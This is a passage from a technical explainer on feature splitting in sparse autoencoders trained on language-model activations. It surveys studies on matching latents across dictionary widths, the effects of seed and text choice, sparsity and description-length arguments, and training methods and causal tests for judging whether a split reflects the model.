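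If each latent in a larger dictionary is matched to the latent in a smaller one with the highest decoder cosine, and no threshold is set, every latent gets a parent, even those with no real parent. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) matched latents this way in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained their autoencoders on text embeddings (lists of numbers that each summarise a whole text) of about 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts.

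Some of the groups made sense. For example, a latent for periodicity appeared at every width, alongside more specific latents such as one for regular oscillations in blazars, a type of active galaxy. Another group began with a latent for luminous blue variables (LBV), which are unstable massive stars. In the largest dictionary, the group also included latents for Lemaître–Tolman–Bondi (LTB) models of the universe and for Lyman break galaxies (LBG). These topics have little in common apart from their abbreviations. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that the similar abbreviations produced the match, and conclude that the two later latents are novel rather than children. Both latents had low decoder cosines with the supposed parent, so a cosine threshold would have excluded them.

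The researchers also checked whether matching was consistent across three dictionaries, with 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents. They matched the largest to the smallest directly, then again through the middle one. Clean splitting should give the same groups both times. Some groups matched perfectly, but nearly all of them contained at most three latents, and the overlap for the rest was generally between 0 and 0.6. The larger dictionaries also allowed more active latents per abstract (16, 32 and 64), so width may not be the only cause of the mismatches.

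High scores on several measures don't guarantee that two latents have the same meaning. When O'Neill and colleagues compared the astrophysics and computer-science dictionaries, they found ten pairs of latents with little overlap in meaning, despite decoder cosines above 0.95 and an average activation similarity of 0.91. One pair was labelled "substructure in dark matter and galaxies" and "subgraphs and their representations". These labels may exaggerate the difference. A language model wrote each one from only five top abstracts in one field, so a latent for parts of larger structures could have received either label. Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same problem when they interpreted BERT neurons using different bodies of text.

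In a further test, the researchers replaced the description of each astrophysics latent related to machine learning with that of the closest computer-science latent, then measured how well the new description predicted when the astrophysics latent fired.

| Astrophysics latent | Closest computer-science latent | Decoder cosine | Activation similarity | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial neural networks | Artificial neural networks | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0 |
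| Generative adversarial networks | Generative adversarial networks | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Regression analysis | Regression techniques and applications | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Automation and machine learning | Automation in computational processes | 0.90 | 0.77 | −0.25 |

The pair with the highest similarity on both measures had the least interchangeable descriptions, while two latents for artificial neural networks had almost no activation similarity. Each F1 score came from only six abstracts, which is too few to detect small changes and makes the drop of 0.25 uncertain. Still, the table gives reason not to treat any one of these numbers as a measure of shared meaning.

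### Random seeds and the choice of text

Co-activation similarity depends on the text as well as on the latents. If a child latent that fires on hyphens after number words accounts for 50% of its parent's energy in business news but 10% in recipes, its co-activation similarity to the parent falls from 0.71 to 0.32 with no change to either dictionary. Decoder cosine would be the same in both cases.

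Suvorikova and colleagues measured this effect in the model trained on children's stories. They compared five dictionaries, identical except for their seeds, on stories about animals and stories about families. For selected pairs of latents, they tested whether the transported fraction was the same for both topics. After correcting for the number of tests, they found a significant difference in 91 of 120. This is another reason to compare a parent and its children on the same text.

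The average cost of matching two whole dictionaries was also 2.6% higher for stories about families. The choice of seeds contributed about twice as much uncertainty to this difference as the choice of stories. The difference did not hold generally in GPT-2 and two other larger models, so it is weak evidence about families as a topic.

A more consistent result from the larger models was that latents with little energy contributed disproportionately to the mismatch between dictionaries trained with different seeds. When the researchers ranked latents by energy, the lowest-ranked latents, which together held only 10% of the energy, accounted for 28% to 40% of the mismatch. The highest-ranked latents, which held 50% of the energy, accounted for 16% to 29%. Narrow children often have little energy, so they may be among the latents most likely to change with the seed.

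A researcher who compares one narrow dictionary with one wide one can't tell how many of the differences come from width. Training a second narrow dictionary with another seed would provide a baseline. When Bricken and colleagues compared two models using dictionaries of 4,096 latents each, the median correlation between a latent's activations and those of its closest match in the other dictionary was 0.72. A perfect child with half of its parent's energy would score about the same, so without a baseline, a score of 0.7 could reflect either a split or ordinary variation between training runs.

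## Whether a split belongs to the model or to the autoencoder

A second narrow dictionary can show that a split is more than ordinary variation between training runs, but not that the language model itself makes the distinction. An autoencoder learns from the model's activations on some body of text and is trained to keep few latents active, so a clear set of children could come from the model, the text or the sparsity penalty. Researchers disagree about which of these is the usual source.

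### Three accounts of splitting

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that a dictionary of unlimited width would return an idealised set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters. A small dictionary has too few latents to separate the features in a cluster, so one broader latent covers roughly the same inputs as all of them. Features in a cluster have similar directions because they lead to similar predictions. For example, several features for full stops in different contexts would all predict a space and a capital letter.

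This account explains why some latents in the small dictionaries fired on every instance of a single token, such as the "P" that begins "Pattern". Those latents were puzzling because the model can learn what usually follows "P" without using this layer, so a feature for every "P" would be of little use there. But if the model has many features for "P" in particular contexts, a small dictionary would merge them into one latent that fires on every "P". The wider dictionaries did contain the context-specific latents.

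Other researchers think that the narrow latents are combinations of more basic features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The larger dictionary seems to have split "blue" into three children, but it has also split "square" into three, and "blue square" is a child of both. The researchers did find latents in larger dictionaries that closely matched several latents in a smaller one.

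The model might also represent something continuous, which Bricken and colleagues call a feature manifold. Suppose that it represents the time of day as a point on a circle, and that an autoencoder divides the circle into $k$ equal arcs, with one latent for each. The average reconstruction error, as a share of the squared length of the activations, is

$$\frac12-\frac{k}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{k}$$

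The error is 18% with four latents, 5% with eight and 1.3% with sixteen. It never reaches zero, so wider dictionaries can keep splitting the circle indefinitely. The boundaries are also arbitrary, because rotating all the arcs by the same angle leaves the error unchanged. But boundaries aren't arbitrary on every circle. Leask and colleagues cite a finding that a cluster of GPT-2 latents reconstructs the activations for weekday names as a cycle, and a split into seven latents, one for each day, would hardly be arbitrary.

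Similar decoder directions fit all three accounts. If the directions for colours and shapes are perpendicular and equally long, "blue square" and "blue circle" have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because they share "blue". Neighbouring arcs of a circle also have similar directions.

### Why a sparsity penalty favours combinations

Suppose that properties A and B are independent, that each is present on 30% of tokens, and that each adds its own direction to the activations. With one latent for each property, the average number active is 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60. The dictionary could instead have latents for "A only", "B only" and "both", with the direction for "both" equal to the sum of the other two. The average is then

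$$0.3\times0.7+0.7\times0.3+0.3\times0.3=0.51$$

The reconstruction is identical, but on average 15% fewer latents are active. In general, the average number of active latents falls by the probability that A and B occur together. An L1 penalty also favours this recoding, though by less. If the two directions are perpendicular unit vectors, the latent for "both" has an activation of $\sqrt2$, and the average sum of activations falls from 0.60 to 0.55.

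The latent for "both" takes a place in the dictionary that could have gone to another feature. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 per active latent, and a rare feature C adds a direction of length one that no latent yet represents. If A and B occur together on 9% of tokens, the latent for "both" saves $0.1\times0.09=0.009$ per token. A latent for C removes an error of 1 wherever C occurs but adds a penalty of 0.1, so it saves 0.9 times C's frequency. The latent for "both" therefore lowers the loss more if C occurs on fewer than 1% of tokens, whether or not the model ever uses A and B in combination.

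### When a combination shortens the description

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing dictionaries by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the latents' activations. If latents are simply on or off, and each is transmitted separately, a latent that fires with probability $p$ needs an average of

$$H(p)=-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

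bits per token. Separate latents for A and B need $2H(0.3)=1.76$ bits, while the three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both" need $2H(0.21)+H(0.09)=1.92$. By this criterion the split isn't worthwhile, even though it is sparser.

The result changes when A and B tend to occur together. In each row below, both properties are still present on 30% of tokens.

| Tokens with both A and B | Correlation | Active latents, separate | Active latents, split | Bits, separate | Bits, split |
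|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 1.76 | 1.92 |
| 15% | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 1.76 | 1.83 |
| 20% | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.76 | 1.66 |

The two descriptions are equally long when A and B occur together on about 17% of tokens, a correlation of about 0.4. Above that, the combination is common enough to justify its own latent.

The criterion depends on transmitting each latent separately. If the code could use the way latents occur together, the two dictionaries would need the same number of bits in every row (1.76, 1.71 and 1.57), because each dictionary's activations can be computed from the other's. Ayonrinde and colleagues require separate transmission because they want people to be able to understand one latent without knowing the state of the others. The criterion therefore measures how convenient a dictionary is for its readers, and a model could still have a dedicated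 feature for a rare combination or lack one for a common combination.

Description length can also favour keeping a parent latent. Suppose 10% of inputs concern animals and 3% concern birds. Separate latents for "bird" and "other animal" need 0.560 bits per input. Transmitting "animal" first, and then whether the animal is a bird only if "animal" is active, needs 0.557. The second method always gives a shorter code, though here by less than 1%. A sparsity penalty favours the first method, because the second activates two latents for every bird.

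At the limit of splitting, a dictionary has one latent for every possible input. Its reconstruction is perfect and only one latent is ever active, but it reveals nothing about how inputs are related. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare this extreme with an ordinary GPT-2 autoencoder, using the approximate upper bound

$$L_0\,(B+\log_2D)$$

where $L_0$ is the number of active latents, $B$ is the number of bits for each activation and $D$ is the dictionary's width. With 65 active latents out of 25,000, and 7 bits for each activation, the ordinary autoencoder needs 1,405 bits per token. For sequences of 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, the extreme dictionary has $50{,}257^{128}$ latents, and specifying one of them takes 1,999 bits. The formula then gives 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 bits. The paper's figure is 13,993, apparently because the researchers multiplied 7 by 1,999 instead of adding them.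 Either way, the sparsest dictionary has the longer description, although it is also exact, while the ordinary one explains only 93% of the variance.

The researchers also tried the criterion on images of handwritten digits. Among autoencoders with the same reconstruction error, the one with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes that several digits share. A wider, sparser one had latents that looked like whole digits from the training set. This result is sensible, but people already know that digits consist of strokes, and they have no comparable knowledge of the parts of a language model's activations.

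### Taking latents apart

To test whether latents are combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. They call this a meta-autoencoder and its latents meta-latents. The first autoencoder had 49,152 latents for GPT-2. The meta-autoencoder had 2,304 meta-latents and used an average of four to reconstruct each decoder direction.

Many latents decomposed in ways that made sense. A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. One for the Android operating system decomposed into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Feature absorption would produce a first-letter component like the one in the Einstein latent, since the "short" latent in the spelling experiments also contained a small part of the direction for S.

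The researchers tested the decompositions of 1,000 latents by giving GPT-4o-mini the explanations of each latent's meta-latents and asking which of five latents they described. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But this test was fairly easy, because the other four latents were random. GPT-4o-mini had also written each meta-latent's explanation from the latents that used it, including the one being tested. A harder test would make GPT-4o-mini choose among sibling latents, such as those for Einstein and other German physicists.

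The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary GPT-2 dictionary of size 3,072. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from an ordinary dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. This is good evidence that latents in wide dictionaries share parts, and that narrower dictionaries contain many of those parts.

This is weaker evidence that the latents contain nothing beyond those parts. The meta-autoencoder explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the other 45% could include whatever makes a narrow latent useful to the model. Another of the researchers' experiments suggests that some of this unexplained variance matters. When they replaced groups of latents in a narrow dictionary with their closest matches from a wider one, fewer latents were active and the reconstruction improved, on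 average. If the new latents had been exact combinations of the old ones, fewer would have been active but the reconstruction would have been no better.

### One attribute, ten latents

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) gives the clearest example of a split without a recognisable meaning. It studies how GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The answer, here Mary, can be the first or second name in the sentence, so its position is an attribute with only two values.

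The researchers built a dictionary from labelled examples, with one direction for each position and one for each name. They changed the position by subtracting the old position's direction and adding the new one's. On more than 80% of examples, the model gave the same answer as it did with activations from a sentence that had the new position. Two directions were therefore usually enough to control how the model used this attribute.

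In the activations of one attention head, sparse autoencoders trained on the same task repeatedly divided the position attribute among ten or more latents instead of two. Each latent fired on a small set of sentences with the same position, the sets hardly overlapped, and none had a clear meaning. Lack of space was not the reason, because even autoencoders with thousands of latents missed most of the names of the giver (John), which the model also uses at this point. They never found good latents for more than 22 givers, although the dataset has 216 names.

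Makelov and colleagues suspected that the autoencoders had overfitted, so they compared runs with different seeds and with different training data. In both cases, the position latents were more similar than expected by chance. The split was therefore partly reproducible, even though two directions were enough to control the model's behaviour.

Reproducing a split across seeds can't show whether it belongs to the model, because the runs share the same activations and the same loss. If that loss favours a particular way of dividing the inputs, most runs will tend towards it, whether or not the model uses the division. Combinations such as "A and B" should also recur, because combining the pairs that occur together most often lowers the loss most in every run. Bricken and colleagues found similar latents in two separately trained language models, but they acknowledge that a consistent effect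 of dictionary learning could also produce such agreement. A split that fails to recur may still belong to the model, since a run can miss a rare feature.

Makelov and colleagues also reproduced over-splitting in artificial data, where each activation came from one of two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. An ideal autoencoder would have one latent per cloud. But at every penalty strength they tried, they could construct an autoencoder with 1,000 randomly chosen latents and a lower total loss than the ideal one. They estimated the losses for unlimited data, so a shortage of examples can't explain the result. The autoencoders they trained also learned many latents. An autoencoder can therefore divide a group that has no subgroups.

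The ten position latents may still be meaningful. Real activations have more structure than round clouds, and the latents may follow a regularity that people haven't recognised. Makelov and colleagues suggest that the two-valued attribute might not belong to the best sparse description of the activations.

### Splits that come from the text

Some latents reflect which words are common in the training text. In a control with shuffled weights, Bricken and colleagues found single-token latents and latents that fired on seemingly arbitrary subsets of contexts such as code and LaTeX. They couldn't find convincing interpretations for the latter, and concluded that training had given the real model richer structure than the text alone would provide.

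The same control would work for splitting. A researcher could train a narrow and a wide dictionary on the shuffled model and look for parent and child latents in the usual way. If single-token latents split as cleanly there as in the real model, such splits are not evidence of anything the model has learned.

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimate in *Tokenized SAEs* that 35% to 45% of the latents in a public set of GPT-2 autoencoders mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. Some short sequences occur more than a million times as often as others, so an autoencoder reduces its average error most by reconstructing the common ones well. The last few tokens also determine much of the activation, even in later layers.

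As the dictionaries in a series grew wider, individual latents responded to fewer tokens. Small dictionaries had no room for latents specific to one or a few tokens, medium ones had latents that covered several tokens, and large ones had latents for particular tokens. This looks just like feature splitting, and word frequency probably helps determine which latents split first. The filtered runs in the hyphen experiment relied on a similar effect, since they made hyphens more common in the training text.

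Dooms and Wilhelm propose giving the autoencoder a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. It adds the current token's vector to the reconstruction, so the latents only have to supply what the context contributes. With the table, fewer than 5% of latents fired strongly on any single token, and the autoencoders achieved the same reconstruction with about 25% fewer active latents. In a small blind comparison of 20 latents from each dictionary, the average complexity score rose from 1.7 to 3.0 out of 5 for a Top-K design. These results don't show that the latents the table replaced were artefacts, because a language model has to represent the current token.

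### Why "the" in physics might need its own feature

Bricken and colleagues expected the model to represent "the" and physics separately, and were surprised to find latents for "the" in particular subjects. They accept that the L1 penalty may have produced some of them. But they also argue that representing the combination is useful to the model, because it allows sharper predictions.

In a one-layer model, the effects of separate features on the logits roughly add up. Suppose that "the" adds 1 to the logit of "Lagrangian" and a physics context adds 3. Together they add 4, which makes "Lagrangian" about 55 times as likely relative to a word whose logit is unchanged. If it should be about 400 times as likely after "the" in physics, the logit has to rise by 6. The model could raise the effect of the physics context from 3 to 5, but it would then predict "Lagrangian" too often after other words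 in physics. A feature for "the" in physics can add the missing 2 without changing the predictions after those other words.

According to this argument, the narrow latent does something the two broader ones can't. The argument applies most clearly to a one-layer model. In a deeper model, a later layer could detect that "the" and physics are both present and add the missing 2, and separate features would then be enough in the earlier layer.

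### Training methods that treat splitting as a defect

Several recent methods are designed to reduce splitting. A Matryoshka autoencoder calculates the reconstruction error several times, using only the first group of latents, then the first two groups, and so on up to the whole dictionary. Training minimises the sum of these errors. The first group is too small to have separate latents for commas, periods and question marks, so its error is lower with a single latent for punctuation. If later latents represented punctuation in its place, the first group's error would increase.

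Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, report that Matryoshka autoencoders split, absorbed and combined features much less than other designs in SAEBench's tests on Gemma 2 2B, and that their reconstruction was competitive. They add that the latents still vary between runs and that some remain redundant.

Their own method selects latents by how much each one affects the model's predictions. For each latent in the smallest group, they multiply its activation by the sensitivity of the next-token loss to its direction. They keep the fewest latents that account for 90% of the total effect, then train a new autoencoder with those latents' encoder directions fixed and everything else reinitialized. After seven rounds with dictionaries of about 65,000 latents, 197 latents had been kept in both of the last two selections. Autoencoders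 built around these latents improved on several SAEBench measures.

Choosing latents by their effect on predictions comes closer to testing whether the model uses them than choosing them by reconstruction does. But the method considers only latents in the smallest group, so it can't show that a narrow child matters. Each round also copies the selected encoder directions into the next, so the fact that a latent keeps being selected doesn't show that independent runs would find it.

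Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, argue that splitting occurs because the usual penalties look at one token at a time. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 on each of four tokens. Splitting it cleanly into two children that cover two tokens each leaves the usual penalties unchanged. Jin and colleagues instead calculate the length of each latent's list of activations across a whole batch of tokens. The single latent has length

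$$\sqrt{1^2+1^2+1^2+1^2}=2$$

while each child has length $\sqrt2$, for a total of 2.83. Adding these lengths to the loss makes splitting more expensive. To avoid merging unrelated latents, C2R compares each latent only with the one whose decoder direction is most similar, and weights the penalty by the square of their cosine similarity.

Jin and colleagues report that C2R reduced both splitting and absorption without harming reconstruction. They say Matryoshka autoencoders also reduce both but make reconstruction somewhat worse. Their proof that C2R's penalty discourages absorption relies on a condition about how strongly the general and specific features are active. This condition held in 88.1% of 4,555 pairs of latents involved in absorption.

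These results show that training methods can reduce splitting, but not that the splits were false. C2R treats similar decoder directions as a sign of redundancy, but in the account that Bricken and colleagues prefer, genuine features also have similar directions when they lead to similar predictions. C2R could therefore merge the base64 latents for letters and digits, even though the model predicts different tokens after them. Good average reconstruction doesn't rule this out, because a distinction that matters on only a few tokens barely affects the average. Measuring next-token predictions on just the tokens where the missing child latents used to fire would be a useful check.

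### Tests of what the model uses

To find out whether a child is only a combination, a researcher can isolate the part of its direction that the broader latents don't explain. For "the" in physics, this means writing

$$d_{\text{child}}=\alpha\,d_{\text{the}}+\beta\,d_{\text{physics}}+r$$

with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ chosen to make the remainder $r$ as small as possible. The researcher then removes only the contribution from $r$ in passages where the child fires. If words like "Lagrangian" become less likely, the model uses something that "the" and physics don't supply separately. If removing $r$ matters no more than removing a random direction of the same size, the child is probably a combination that the sparsity penalty favoured. In a deep model, a negative result applies only to the layer tested, since a later layer may still combine the two.

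Exchanging siblings tests whether the model treats them differently. In the experiment by Makelov and colleagues, a researcher could replace the contribution of one position latent with an equally strong one from another. The model's answer should change if the two latents stand for different positions and stay the same otherwise. This result would mean that the model uses the two positions but not the ten-way split, at least in this task. With the base64 latents, by contrast, replacing the digit latent with the letter latent should make the model predict more digits immediately after a digit.

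When siblings divide a continuous property, such as the time of day, the boundary between them needs a separate test. A researcher could order passages by time and compare the model's predictions for neighbouring times. If the predictions change no faster where the active latent changes than they do elsewhere, the model has no boundary there. Training another dictionary on the same model with a different seed should then move the boundary between the latents, for example from noon to two o'clock.
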